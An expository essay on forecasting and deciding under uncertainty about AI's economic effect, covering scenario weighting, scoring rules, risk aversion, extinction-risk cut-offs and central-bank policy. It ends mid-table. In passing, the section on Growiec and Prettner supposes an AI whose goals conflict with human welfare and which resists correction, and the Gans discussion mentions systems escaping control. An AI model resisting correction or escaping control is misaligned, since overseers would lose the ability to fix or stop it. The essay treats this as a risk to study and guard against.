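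Next the forecaster needs scenarios that exclude one another and together cover everything that could happen. A list of vivid stories usually does neither, since an AI boom, mass unemployment and a trade war could all happen at once, and a future in which AI matters little might fit none of them. Two yes-or-no questions produce suitable scenarios. Does AI cause a catastrophe by 2050? If not, can it do most paid work by then? Every future falls into exactly one of the three resulting scenarios, and the forecaster gives each a probability and an effect. The numbers here are invented.

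| Scenario | Probability | Effect on income per person in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | 80% | +10% |
| Boom | 10% | +400% |
| Disaster | 10% | −90% |

Combining the scenarios gives a mixture distribution. The chance of any outcome is the sum, over all scenarios, of each scenario's probability times the chance of that outcome within it. The median effect is +10%, and the mean is +39% (0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 400 − 0.1 × 90). The chance of a loss is 10%.

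### What each number hides

All three figures are correct, and each misleads on its own.

The median doesn't depend on how large the extremes are, and it depends little on how likely they are. If the forecaster raised the chance of disaster from 10% to 49% and lowered the chance of ordinary progress by the same amount, the median would still be +10%.

The forecaster doesn't expect the mean, +39%, in any scenario, and income ends up below it in 90% of cases. The boom adds 40 points to the mean, and the other two scenarios together subtract about 1. Gains can also move the mean further than losses can, because a loss can't exceed 100% while a gain has no limit. With the chance of a boom fixed at 10%, the chance of disaster would have to reach 49% before the mean fell to zero.

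The 10% chance of a loss would be the same if the bad outcome were a 1% loss instead of a 90% one.

A forecast near zero can mislead by hiding large possible gains and losses. Suppose the forecaster reports AI's average effect on annual growth, as many economists do, instead of its effect on the level of income. Over the 24 years to 2050, the three effects work out at about +0.4, +6.9 and −9.1 percentage points a year. Their weighted average is 0.32 + 0.69 − 0.91, or +0.1 points. Someone certain that AI would hardly matter would give the same number, and only the spread of the two forecasts would show how much the forecasters disagree.

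Each scenario also needs its own distribution, because ordinary progress could easily turn out worse or better than +10%. If its effect follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance of a negative effect is 16%. The overall chance of a loss is then 0.8 × 16% + 10%, or about 23%, more than twice the earlier figure. Most of the added risk is of small losses, so the forecaster should report the chances of small and large losses separately.

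| Effect on income per person in 2050 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Loss of more than half | 10% |
| Smaller loss | 13% |
| Gain of less than half | 67% |
| Larger gain | 10% |

In words, the forecast is that AI will most likely leave people somewhat richer than they would have been without it, with a one-in-ten chance of multiplying their income and a one-in-ten chance of destroying most of it.

### Four ways to report it

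Institutions that forecast the economy use several formats, and each shows a different part of the same beliefs.

Many forecasters publish scenarios without probabilities. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) ran in December 2025 with about 30 of its staff and 15 outside experts. Participants worked through two scenarios in which AI matches human experts within five years. In "baseline diffusion", regulation, public resistance and power shortages slow its spread, and in 2027 investors start to doubt the AI labs' projections. In "runaway diffusion", firms adopt AI with little restraint, robots build more robots, and some companies run with few or no employees. The participants first assumed that governments did nothing, then discussed possible responses.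 They expected productivity to rise and many workers to lose their jobs in both scenarios, but could not tell whether prices would rise or fall.

The group didn't have to agree on how likely either scenario was, so it could focus on policies that would help in both, such as benefits that don't depend on having a job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, defends this approach. It recommends treating forecasts of advanced AI the way defence planners treat a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first settling its probability. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the researchers directed and checked them.

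But like Warsh's illustrative scenarios, these come without weights, so they don't show whether the overall effect is positive or negative. Readers have to weight the scenarios themselves, and the name "baseline" encourages them to give that one the most weight. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that policymakers can't assume any single "baseline" AI future, and their own baseline has much faster AI progress than the typical economist expects.

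Unlike unweighted scenarios, weighted ones let a forecaster compute the expected effect and the chance of a loss, and revise the weights when evidence arrives. But the results depend on small probabilities that nobody can estimate well. If the chance of a boom in the worked example were 5% instead of 10%, and the other 5% went to ordinary progress, the mean would drop from +39% to about +20%. The forecaster may have no good reason to prefer 10% to 5%.

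A fan chart shows a central forecast surrounded by shaded bands that widen with time, each covering a stated share of the probability. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts behind the government's budget, uses fan charts for growth, inflation and borrowing. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, has a central forecast of 1% growth in 2027, with a one-in-five chance that growth exceeds 2¼% and a similar chance that the economy shrinks. The distribution also helps readers interpret single numbers. The government meets its main borrowing rule by £15 billion in the central forecast, but the OBR calculates that this margin gives it only a 56% chance of meeting the rule.

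Fan charts suit a repeated forecast because anyone can check later whether outcomes fell inside the bands as often as they should. But the OBR builds its bands from past errors and assumes that future errors will resemble them, and none of those past errors came from AI that could do most jobs. The OBR also notes that its charts don't account for how uncertain the present is. Fan charts usually leave out the ends of the distribution too. The OBR's cover the middle 80%, and a similar chart of the worked example would leave out both the boom and the disaster.

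The last format, which Greaves explored, uses a range of probabilities. Suppose the forecaster gives the boom a 1% to 20% chance and the disaster a 1% to 30% chance, with the remaining probability on ordinary progress. The mean effect then lies anywhere between −16% and +87%. The forecaster can report that the most likely effect is a gain but that the sign of the average effect is unknown. Ranges are hard to check, however, because a wide enough range is never wrong.

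| Format | What a reader of the worked example sees |
|---|---|
| Scenarios without probabilities | +10%, +400% and −90%, with no idea which to expect |
| Weighted scenarios | The same three effects, at 80%, 10% and 10% |
| Fan chart of the middle 80% | A narrow band around +10% |
| Ranges of probabilities | A likely gain, and an average effect between −16% and +87% |

Weighted scenarios with ranges around the weights are the best choice for AI in most cases. Readers can easily see and correct their false precision, but if a fan chart leaves out a possible disaster, readers can't work out from the chart what is missing.

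### How official forecasters handle AI

Official forecasters mostly put a small positive effect from AI in their central forecast and treat the danger as a financial one.

The IMF forecasts world growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that the IMF assumes the boom in demand for AI will moderate, so its forecasts are conditional on one path for AI. An IMF official named an AI-related fall in share prices as one of the main risks. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) had already judged the risks more balanced than in April, but still warned that financial markets might reprice. The IMF also quantifies bad cases, mostly for risks other than AI. In April, its staff estimated that larger and longer-lasting increases in energy prices would cut world growth to 2.5% in 2026, and that more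 damage to energy infrastructure would cut it to about 2%. The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes a central projection, a chart of the uncertainty around world growth and inflation, and a scenario for commodity and bond markets.

The best-known IMF figure about AI doesn't show whether the effect on workers will be positive or negative. Kristalina Georgieva, the fund's head, told an audience in Bangkok in October that AI would affect around 40% of jobs, augmenting, downgrading or eliminating them. That total adds the jobs AI improves to the jobs it destroys.

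The OBR expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth by the medium term. It describes the scale and timing as highly uncertain, but its list of main risks mentions AI only as a possible boost. An earlier OBR estimate, in Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), put the possible gain at up to 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade. The two-sided part of the forecast is about productivity in general. If productivity grew 0.5 points a year faster than expected, annual borrowing could be about £50 billion lower by 2030–31, and if it grew 0.5 points slower, about £40 billion higher. In proportion, an AI boost that never came could add up to £16 billion a year, about as much as the government's whole £15 billion margin. (The true figure would be smaller, because the boost builds up gradually.)

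For longer horizons, the OBR publishes projections instead of forecasts. Its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) projects the public finances over 50 years, with productivity growing by 1.4% a year in the baseline, and cautions against treating its scenarios as forecasts. It includes a box on how AI could affect the labour share and tax receipts. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) is similarly cautious, calling AI's impact highly uncertain and presenting it through an illustrative scenario. Official forecasters therefore stop giving probabilities at roughly the horizon where the sign of AI's effect becomes most uncertain.

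The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which produces economic and budget forecasts for Congress, expressed more doubt about direction, writing in a December 2024 report that it did not know whether AI would raise or lower federal revenue and spending. Its February 2026 outlook still had to use one number, and included a boost from AI of about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The CBO also publishes ranges around its growth forecasts, based on its past errors, that should contain the outcome about two thirds of the time, but these have the same weakness as the OBR's bands.

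The Bank of England has been moving away from fan charts. After it badly underestimated inflation in 2021 and 2022, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report recommended replacing the fan charts, which the Bank had published since 1996, with alternative scenarios, because the charts had weak foundations and told the public little. In May 2025 the Bank published two scenarios beside its central projection, one with weaker spending and one with more stubborn inflation. AI has appeared more in the Bank's warnings about financial stability. In October 2025 its Financial Policy Committee judged that the share prices of AI companies looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp correction had grown.

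Bernanke was right that scenarios can explain what might go wrong and that fan charts, which are based on past forecast errors, can't. But scenarios without probabilities lose the one thing fan charts did well, which was to quantify the chance of a bad outcome. A central bank could publish both the explanation and the odds by attaching rough probabilities to its scenarios.

### How a direction gets lost

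Forecasters who believe that both directions are possible can still publish a forecast with only one, usually through a routine step in the calculation.

Surveys often report the median answer to each question. Suppose three people forecast the chances of ordinary progress, boom and disaster.

| Forecaster | Ordinary progress | Boom | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 50% | 40% | 10% |
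| Third | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Median of the three | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean of the three | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The medians add up to 70%, and the missing 30% is probability that the second forecaster put on a good outcome and the third put on a bad one. Researchers like medians because they protect a survey against typing errors and careless answers. But if the people at the extremes have thought hard about the question, the median discards the answers that matter for the sign. One test is to replace the most extreme answer with an even more extreme one. If the published figure doesn't move, it can't contain information about the tails. Averaging everyone's probabilities first, then taking the median or mean of the combined distribution, keeps the probability on both sides.

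Capping extreme answers does similar damage. If a survey accepted only answers within ±50%, the worked example would become 8 + 5 − 5, a mean of +8%, and the boom and the disaster would look mild and equal in size. With a cap at ±100%, the mean is +9%. Signs that a cap is distorting the results include a cluster of answers exactly at the limit, or an average that changes a lot when the limit moves.

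Conditional and unconditional forecasts can also contradict each other. The overall mean effect must equal the average of the scenario means, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. A forecaster who gives the three scenarios above and an overall mean of +10% has made a mistake, probably by reporting the median as the mean. Medians needn't average out, though the overall median must lie between the lowest and highest scenario medians. Probabilities are easier to check than medians because they must average out exactly. Suppose a forecaster puts the overall chance of a loss at 10%, but also thinks ordinary progress is 80% likely and would bring a 20% chance of a loss. Ordinary progress alone then contributes 16 percentage points, so the overall chance can't be 10%.

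Some sets of scenarios leave out catastrophe. The worst outcomes in the exercise that Barhoumi and colleagues describe are mass job losses and financial stress. Deleting the disaster from the worked example and scaling up the other two probabilities to sum to 100% raises the mean from +39% to +53% and cuts the chance of a loss to zero. Leaving catastrophe out can be reasonable, since economists have no special knowledge of its probability, but the forecast then needs a label such as "if AI causes no catastrophe". Readers can detect the omission by checking whether any scenario includes the worst risk the document mentions.

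Finally, some questions have no observable answer. Nobody will see how the economy would have developed without AI, but forecasters can predict published figures, such as median household income, and state their estimate of the no-AI path separately. Extinction is a harder problem because nobody would be left to confirm that those who predicted it were right, which affects the incentives to forecast honestly.

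### Scoring a two-sided forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a well-known one in 1950. His score is the sum, over all scenarios, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the scenario occurred, 0 if it did not). The logarithmic score is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the scenario that occurred. Lower is better for both scores.

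Suppose a forecaster believes the worked example's probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% but considers reporting a simpler forecast. The table shows the average penalty they should expect, given those beliefs.

| Reported chances (ordinary, boom, disaster) | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% (honest) | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 80%, 19%, 1% (hides the disaster) | 0.36 | 0.81 |
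| 98%, 1%, 1% (hides both) | 0.39 | 0.94 |

For the honest report, the Brier penalty is 0.06 if ordinary progress occurs (0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) and 1.46 if either of the other outcomes does, so the average is 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 1.46 = 0.34. Leaving out the disaster adds little to the average penalty under Brier's rule but much more under the logarithmic rule, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to something that happened. The logarithmic rule is therefore better when the main worry is that forecasters will ignore unlikely extremes.

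If a forecast is a single number and the penalty is its distance from the outcome, the best report is the median, +10%. If the penalty is the square of that distance, the best report is the mean, +39%. Either way, the forecaster has no reason to mention that income might fall by 90%. For outcomes on a continuous scale, researchers often use the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the forecast's whole distribution with the result.

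Even a proper scoring rule fails to encourage honest forecasts when one outcome prevents scoring. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of human extinction by 2050 and will receive a Brier score only if humanity survives. Reporting 0% then gives the best score, whatever the forecaster believes, because the forecast is scored only if extinction doesn't happen. In 2021 Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters try to predict the median forecast of another group working on the same question. Researchers can score these predictions without waiting for the outcome, but two groups with the same blind spot could score well while both being wrong.

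Scores also mean little until there are many of them. The expected gap between the honest report and the one that leaves out the disaster is only 0.02 on Brier's scale, while the honest report's penalty ranges from 0.06 to 1.46 depending on which outcome occurs. Weather forecasters collect hundreds of results a year, but a forecast for 2050 gives one result after 24 years. Sarma and colleagues found that the field has too few settled forecasts to check whether anyone's probabilities about advanced AI are reliable.

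### Nearer questions

Forecasters can get feedback sooner by breaking a distant question into nearer ones. A nearer question is useful only if its answer would change the long-range forecast, and forecasters can check this in advance by writing down how much each possible answer would change it.

Suppose the nearer question is whether US output per hour will grow by more than 4% a year on average in 2029 and 2030. The Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish the figures. The forecaster thinks a yes is 40% likely if the world is heading for a boom or a disaster and 5% likely under ordinary progress. The 40% applies to disaster too because very capable AI would probably raise output before anything went wrong. With a 20% chance of boom or disaster and an 80% chance of ordinary progress, the overall chance of a yes is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%, or 12%. Bayes' rule gives the updated forecasts.

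| | Today | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | 80% | 33% | 86% |
| Boom | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Disaster | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Median effect in 2050 | +10% | +10% | +10% |
| Mean effect in 2050 | +39% | +107% | +30% |

Excellent productivity figures would more than triple this forecaster's estimated chance of disaster but leave the median unchanged. The forecaster can also use the table to check for consistency, because the updated forecasts, weighted by the chance of each answer, have to average out to today's (0.12 × 107 + 0.88 × 30 is about 39). If they don't, the forecaster already expects to revise the forecast in a particular direction and should revise it now.

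This question helps distinguish ordinary progress from the other two scenarios, but it can't distinguish a boom from a disaster because a yes is equally likely in both. To tell those two apart, the forecaster needs questions about control, such as whether each generation of models breaks rules more or less often than the last.

Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a review of a forecast, such as AI completing multi-week software projects without help, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Both are sensible choices, but the second needs a rule for counting, because "half" could mean half of the tasks, the hours or the discoveries. Sarma and colleagues also suggest forecasting how the probabilities would change under different decisions. For example, forecasting a 10% chance of disaster under current policy and 6% if labs had to pass independent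 safety tests before releasing a model would give a government more to act on than a single forecast of 10%.

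## Deciding while the direction is unknown

Governments, firms and households have to act before anyone knows how AI will affect income per person. In the worked example, AI has an 80% chance of raising it by 10%, a 10% chance of raising it by 400% and a 10% chance of cutting it by 90%. Two people can accept this forecast and still disagree about whether it is good news, because they weigh losses differently.

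### The sure outcome worth as much as the gamble

A certainty equivalent is the sure outcome that a person would find as good as a given gamble. Economists usually calculate it with gamma, the Ramsey rule's measure of how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The utility (usefulness) of an income c is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of c when gamma is 1. With a gamma of 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to rich and poor, so the certainty equivalent is the gamble's mean outcome.

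In the worked example, income ends up at 1.1, 5 or 0.1 times its no-AI level. With a gamma of 1, the average utility is

0.8 × ln 1.1 + 0.1 × ln 5 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ 0.007

which is the utility of a sure gain of 0.7%. With a gamma of 2, the certainty equivalent is 1 divided by the average of 1/c. That average is 0.8/1.1 + 0.1/5 + 0.1/0.1, or about 1.75, so the gamble is as bad as a sure loss of 43%.

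The last column of the table gives the chance of disaster at which the certainty equivalent is zero, assuming an 80% chance of ordinary progress, with the other 20% split between boom and disaster.

| Gamma | Certainty equivalent | Chance of disaster at which the sign turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +39% | 18% |
| 1 | +0.7% | 10% |
| 2 | −43% | 2.4% |

Economists who estimate gamma from people's behaviour mostly get values around 1 or 2. At 1, the sign of this forecast is close to a toss-up, and at 2 it is clearly negative. At a gamma of 2, even a boom that brought infinite income would only improve the certainty equivalent from −43% to −42%. To a person with that gamma, research that narrowed the chance of disaster would be far more valuable than research into how rich a boom could make them.

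These figures treat everyone as sharing equally in each outcome. If most of the gains from a boom went to a few owners, the typical household's certainty equivalent would be lower at every gamma. A forecaster should publish the whole distribution and let readers apply their own gamma, because a single certainty equivalent combines beliefs about AI with a particular level of risk aversion.

### Putting a value on survival

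The formula breaks down when the loss is total, because it treats death as a loss of all income. With a gamma of 1 or more, the utility of zero income is minus infinity, so even a tiny chance of extinction would outweigh any benefit. People don't behave this way, since they accept small risks of death every time they drive to work. With a gamma of 0, losing everything is only slightly worse than losing 90%.

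*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) sets the utility of death at zero and adds a constant to the utility of being alive, chosen to match what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. In the United States that is about $10 million per death avoided, or $250,000 per year of life for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times average annual consumption.

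With that value, the worked example gives the following results if the disaster is extinction instead of a 90% loss.

| Gamma | Break-even chance of a 90% loss | Break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 3.4% |

In the bottom row, where gamma is 2, people would tolerate more risk of extinction than of losing 90% of their income, so the formula treats living on $4,000 a year as worse than being dead. Yet hundreds of millions of people live on less than that and want to go on living. The formula is reasonable near today's incomes but unreliable far below them, so it is better for weighing the risk of extinction than the risk of a collapse that people survive.

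### Jones's cut-off risks

In Jones's simplest model, each year of using advanced AI multiplies consumption by a growth factor and carries a fixed chance of ending humanity. Let g be the growth it brings, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. People should keep using AI as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

The left side is the expected loss of life, and the right side is the gain in consumption. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. They should stop when v reaches g/δ.

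Suppose that g is 10% and δ is 1%, so people should stop when v reaches 10. With a gamma of 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold for v to rise from today's 6 to 10. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. With a gamma of 2, consumption needs to rise by only 57%, so people should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If δ is 2% instead, the stopping point is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so they should never start.

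The same rule implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how much extinction risk to accept for faster growth, even though any decision about AI applies to all of them. With a gamma of 2, someone with average US consumption would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth. Someone with half that consumption would accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much would accept at most 0.8%.

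In a richer model, people face the extinction risk once, when they switch the AI on, and growth follows over time. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
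| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When gamma is 2, even infinite consumption adds little utility. Utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so a singularity could add at most one seventh of the maximum. Once future years are discounted, ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, which leaves at most 7.1% of the maximum for the singularity to add.

Longer lives raise the cut-off far more, because they are the same kind of good that extinction destroys. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year for impatience (after allowing for births) and 1% for mortality. If AI halves mortality, the total discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, and the future becomes a third more valuable. People should then accept up to a 25% chance of extinction even if AI leaves their consumption unchanged.

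This result is the weakest part of the paper. It assumes that only the dangerous AI could halve mortality, although narrower systems that design drugs might provide much of the gain with much less risk. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to 10% of people certainly dying. Jones acknowledges that many people see those as very different, and anyone who cares about future generations should, since the 90% who survive can have children. When he puts more weight on the future, the cut-off for a singularity at a gamma of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without health gains and rises from 30% to 91% with them. Because the rule would allow a 91% chance of extinction, there is good reason to distrust its inputs.

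Jones's models also allow only using the AI or giving it up, but people could wait and make it safer. Houlden's extension of *The A.I. Dilemma*, posted on the EA Forum, adds the option of a pause. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that pausing is best in some cases. Money spent on safety could also lower the risk. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per death avoided, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person. That is a ceiling on sensible spending, because nobody knows how much the money would reduce the risk.

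### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious conclusion with similar tools. They divide the risk into four questions. Does AI that outperforms people at every valuable task arrive? Does it take over the main decisions? Do its goals conflict with human welfare? If its goals don't conflict at first, does it resist correction when they later go wrong? Assigning a 50% chance to each gives a total risk of 1/8 + 1/16, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner decline to estimate the four probabilities and instead ask how much risk is worth taking.

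The calculation assumes that growth is 30% a year after a takeover and 1.75% without one. With a discount rate of 3%, the largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28% if gamma is 1.5 and 45% if gamma is 1. If extinction were certain, people should accept the bargain only if they had at least 196 years before it happened.

The choice of gamma explains only part of the gap between 0.28% and Jones's figures. Growiec and Prettner set the utility of life to zero at a consumption of 1, and their published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 on the same scale, so in effect life stops being worth living at about one dollar a year. With a gamma of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. Putting 6 into their formulas raises the cut-off from 0.28% to about 16%. Their requirement of almost perfect safety therefore depends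 on valuing life about 70 times as highly as people do when they take risks for pay.

Their estimates of what safety is worth need similar care. With a gamma of 1, they find that people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. But in a world growing 30% a year, consumption grows eightfold in about seven years, so giving this up means reaching each level of consumption about seven years late. The estimate supports more spending on safety, but it reflects how little people would miss the money in a boom and doesn't measure what a government could raise today.

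Growiec and Prettner argue that a few heads of AI companies and political leaders will probably choose whether to deploy such systems, and that competition may push them to take the gamble. If they are unusually tolerant of risk, humanity will act as if it had a low gamma, whatever most people prefer.

### Adopting slowly and learning on the way

Caution can make sense even without risk aversion if people will learn more later and can't undo what they do now. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which many sectors can each switch to a new technology. Its productivity grows faster than the old technology's, but it may turn out to be harmful, and if it does, some sectors can't switch back. Each year without harm lowers the chance that the technology is harmful. In their example, that chance starts at 20%, and any harm takes 20 years on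 average to appear. After 20 years without harm, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

A sector should switch to a new technology when the extra output it gains now exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. Sectors where harm would be mild should go first. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of sectors can't switch back and that damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 2.6% a year, and nearly 60 if it grows 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because faster growth makes the distant future more valuable, so a delay of a few years matters less.

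Private firms would adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that harms others. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing AI use in each sector or creating a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors adopt AI freely and high-risk sectors wait until a set date.

The adoption dates depend heavily on how productive AI is at the start. The example assumes that the old and new technologies are equally productive at first, so waiting loses nothing in the early years, and by the paper's formula no sector should adopt AI for about 18 years. If AI started out 20% more productive, the first sectors should switch after about three years, though full adoption would still take around 35. AI already saves time in many office jobs, so the shorter wait is more realistic for low-risk work.

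Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the idea that people learn about harm simply as time passes. If they learn only by using AI, adopting it slowly also slows learning. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 20% chance of being harmful and doing damage of 5. Using it for one period has an expected value of zero. If people can withdraw it, full use at once is best in Gans's model, because it reveals whether AI is harmful, and people gain from using it in the second period if it is safe. If they can't withdraw it, it is best for only half the economy to adopt at first.

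Which account is right depends on the harm. Regulators will probably learn how AI tutors affect pupils only from schools that use them, and a school can go back to its old methods. Gans's argument doesn't apply to catastrophic harms, because nobody can learn from an extinction or withdraw a system that has escaped control. Regulators have to learn about those harms from tests before release, and more time helps only if researchers use it to improve the tests.

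### The Federal Reserve's version of the problem

Whether central bankers should raise or lower interest rates already depends on AI. In Money and Banking in August 2026, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz described two opposite errors the Fed could make. If AI makes the economy's capacity grow faster and the Fed doesn't notice, it will mistake the growth for overheating and keep rates too high. If AI disappoints after an investment boom, the Fed will overestimate capacity, keep rates too low and let inflation rise.

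The Fed can't rely on the output gap, its usual guide, to tell them apart. The output gap is actual output minus potential output, which is what the economy can produce without pushing inflation up. Nobody can observe potential output, so economists estimate it and later revise the estimate. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz compared first estimates of the gap with current ones for 111 quarters since 1993. In 21 of those quarters, the first estimate had the opposite sign from the current one. The average revision was 1.2 percentage points.

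The errors also last for years. From 2002 to 2014 every first estimate was too pessimistic, by 1.5 points on average. A rule that moved the interest rate by half a point for each point of the gap would have set the rate about 0.75 points too low on average. The economist Athanasios Orphanides blamed the same kind of mistake for the inflation of the 1970s, when the Fed saw spare capacity that didn't exist.

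Cecchetti and Schoenholtz recommend smaller steps, following an argument that William Brainard made in 1967. Suppose inflation is one point too high, and each point on the interest rate lowers it by either 0.25 or 0.75 points, with equal chances. The average effect is 0.5, so raising the rate by 2 points would hit the target on average, but inflation would end up half a point above or below it. Brainard's formula gives a raise of 0.5 / (0.5² + 0.25²), or 1.6 points, which makes the average squared miss a fifth smaller. But Ulf Söderström showed in 2002 that if the Fed is unsure how persistent inflation is, it may need to react more strongly, because waiting could let inflation become entrenched.

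Their other recommendation is the difference rule, which Orphanides and John Williams developed. Under this rule, the Fed changes the interest rate in response to inflation and to how fast output is growing compared with potential, and ignores the level of the gap. If the Fed has the level of potential output wrong by 2% but its growth rate right, the error doesn't affect the interest rate the rule sets. Orphanides found that early estimates of the change in the gap were about ten times more accurate than estimates of its level. But AI would probably change the growth rate of potential output. If potential growth rose from 2% to 3% unnoticed, a rule that responds half a point for each point of excess growth would raise the interest rate half a point too much in the first year, and again in each later year until falling inflation corrected it. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz call the improvement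 only partial, and it is smallest when potential growth changes.

They also want the Fed to name in advance the evidence that would change its view, report on that evidence on a schedule, and move decisively once it arrives. This would make it harder for policymakers to explain away unwelcome data and make a sudden change less surprising to bond investors. The Fed could also publish how often its past estimates had the wrong sign.

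*How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem 2026), a speech by the president of the St. Louis Fed, favours resisting inflation now and cutting rates later if the productivity gains arrive. His staff put the chance that the US economy had entered a period of high productivity growth by early 2026 at 25%. At those odds, cutting rates early makes sense only if missing a real boom would do more than three times as much harm as easing by mistake. Musalem's best historical evidence is the 1990s, when productivity did accelerate. The Fed declined to raise rates then, but didn't cut them until a financial crisis in 1998.

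His policy also works fairly well if the optimists are right, because a lasting rise in productivity growth raises the neutral interest rate. However, high rates may delay some of the gains.

### What "act now" can mean

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a four-sentence statement, *We Must Act Now*. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published it. The Decoder lists Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among the laureates who signed. The statement warns of a transformation that could be "larger than the Industrial Revolution" and much faster, and it mentions both mass job losses and big gains in living standards, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

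The signatories didn't have to agree on the sign of AI's economic effect. Acemoglu and Korinek both backed the statement, though their growth estimates are far apart. Korinek told Fortune that "we are driving in the fog" (Lichtenberg, 2026). An uncertain direction can be a reason to prepare, so their disagreement doesn't undermine the statement, but it limits what they could jointly recommend.

Responses to the statement showed that limit. The technology newsletter Platformer called it the loudest warning yet about AI and jobs, and asked what people should do about it. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) repeated Platformer's comparison of the statement with a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, in which eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said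 that countries should make "collective, democratic choices" instead of leaving the outcome to market forces.

The statement's one concrete request, quoted by the MIT Stone Center, is for leaders to understand the economics of advanced AI and to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans". Better understanding is useful whatever happens, but steering could help or hurt. It helps if AI would otherwise replace workers without making production much cheaper, as in so-so automation. If AI would replace them at a tenth of the cost, holding it back could lose income that a government might have shared out.

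| Action | If AI raises most people's incomes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Link data on firms' AI use to their prices and hiring | The Fed can cut rates sooner | Governments see the harm sooner |
| Income support that expands automatically with unemployment | Costs little, since few people claim | Replaces lost pay and supports spending |
| Better tests for hidden goals, and working ways to shut systems down | Delays some gains slightly | May prevent a catastrophe |
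| Early interest rate cuts | Supports investment | Adds to inflation |
| Power stations sized for a boom | Relieve a bottleneck | Stand partly idle |
| A halt to more capable models | Gives up large gains | May prevent a catastrophe |

The top three actions are worth taking now because they cost little if they turn out to be unnecessary. The others depend on a forecast of the sign, though governments can often make them less risky by building in stages. A household that buys AI shares as insurance against losing income to AI faces the same problem, because it could lose both its income and its savings if the boom collapses into a recession.

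Waiting also reduces the gains from AI, and the worked example can show when it is still worthwhile. Suppose that AI companies delay each system's release until it passes a test that catches 60% of the systems that would cause a disaster and never stops a safe one. A system that fails is not released, so its effect is zero. The delay cuts the gain from ordinary progress to 8% and the gain from a boom to 350%.

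| Gamma | Release without the test | Release after the test |
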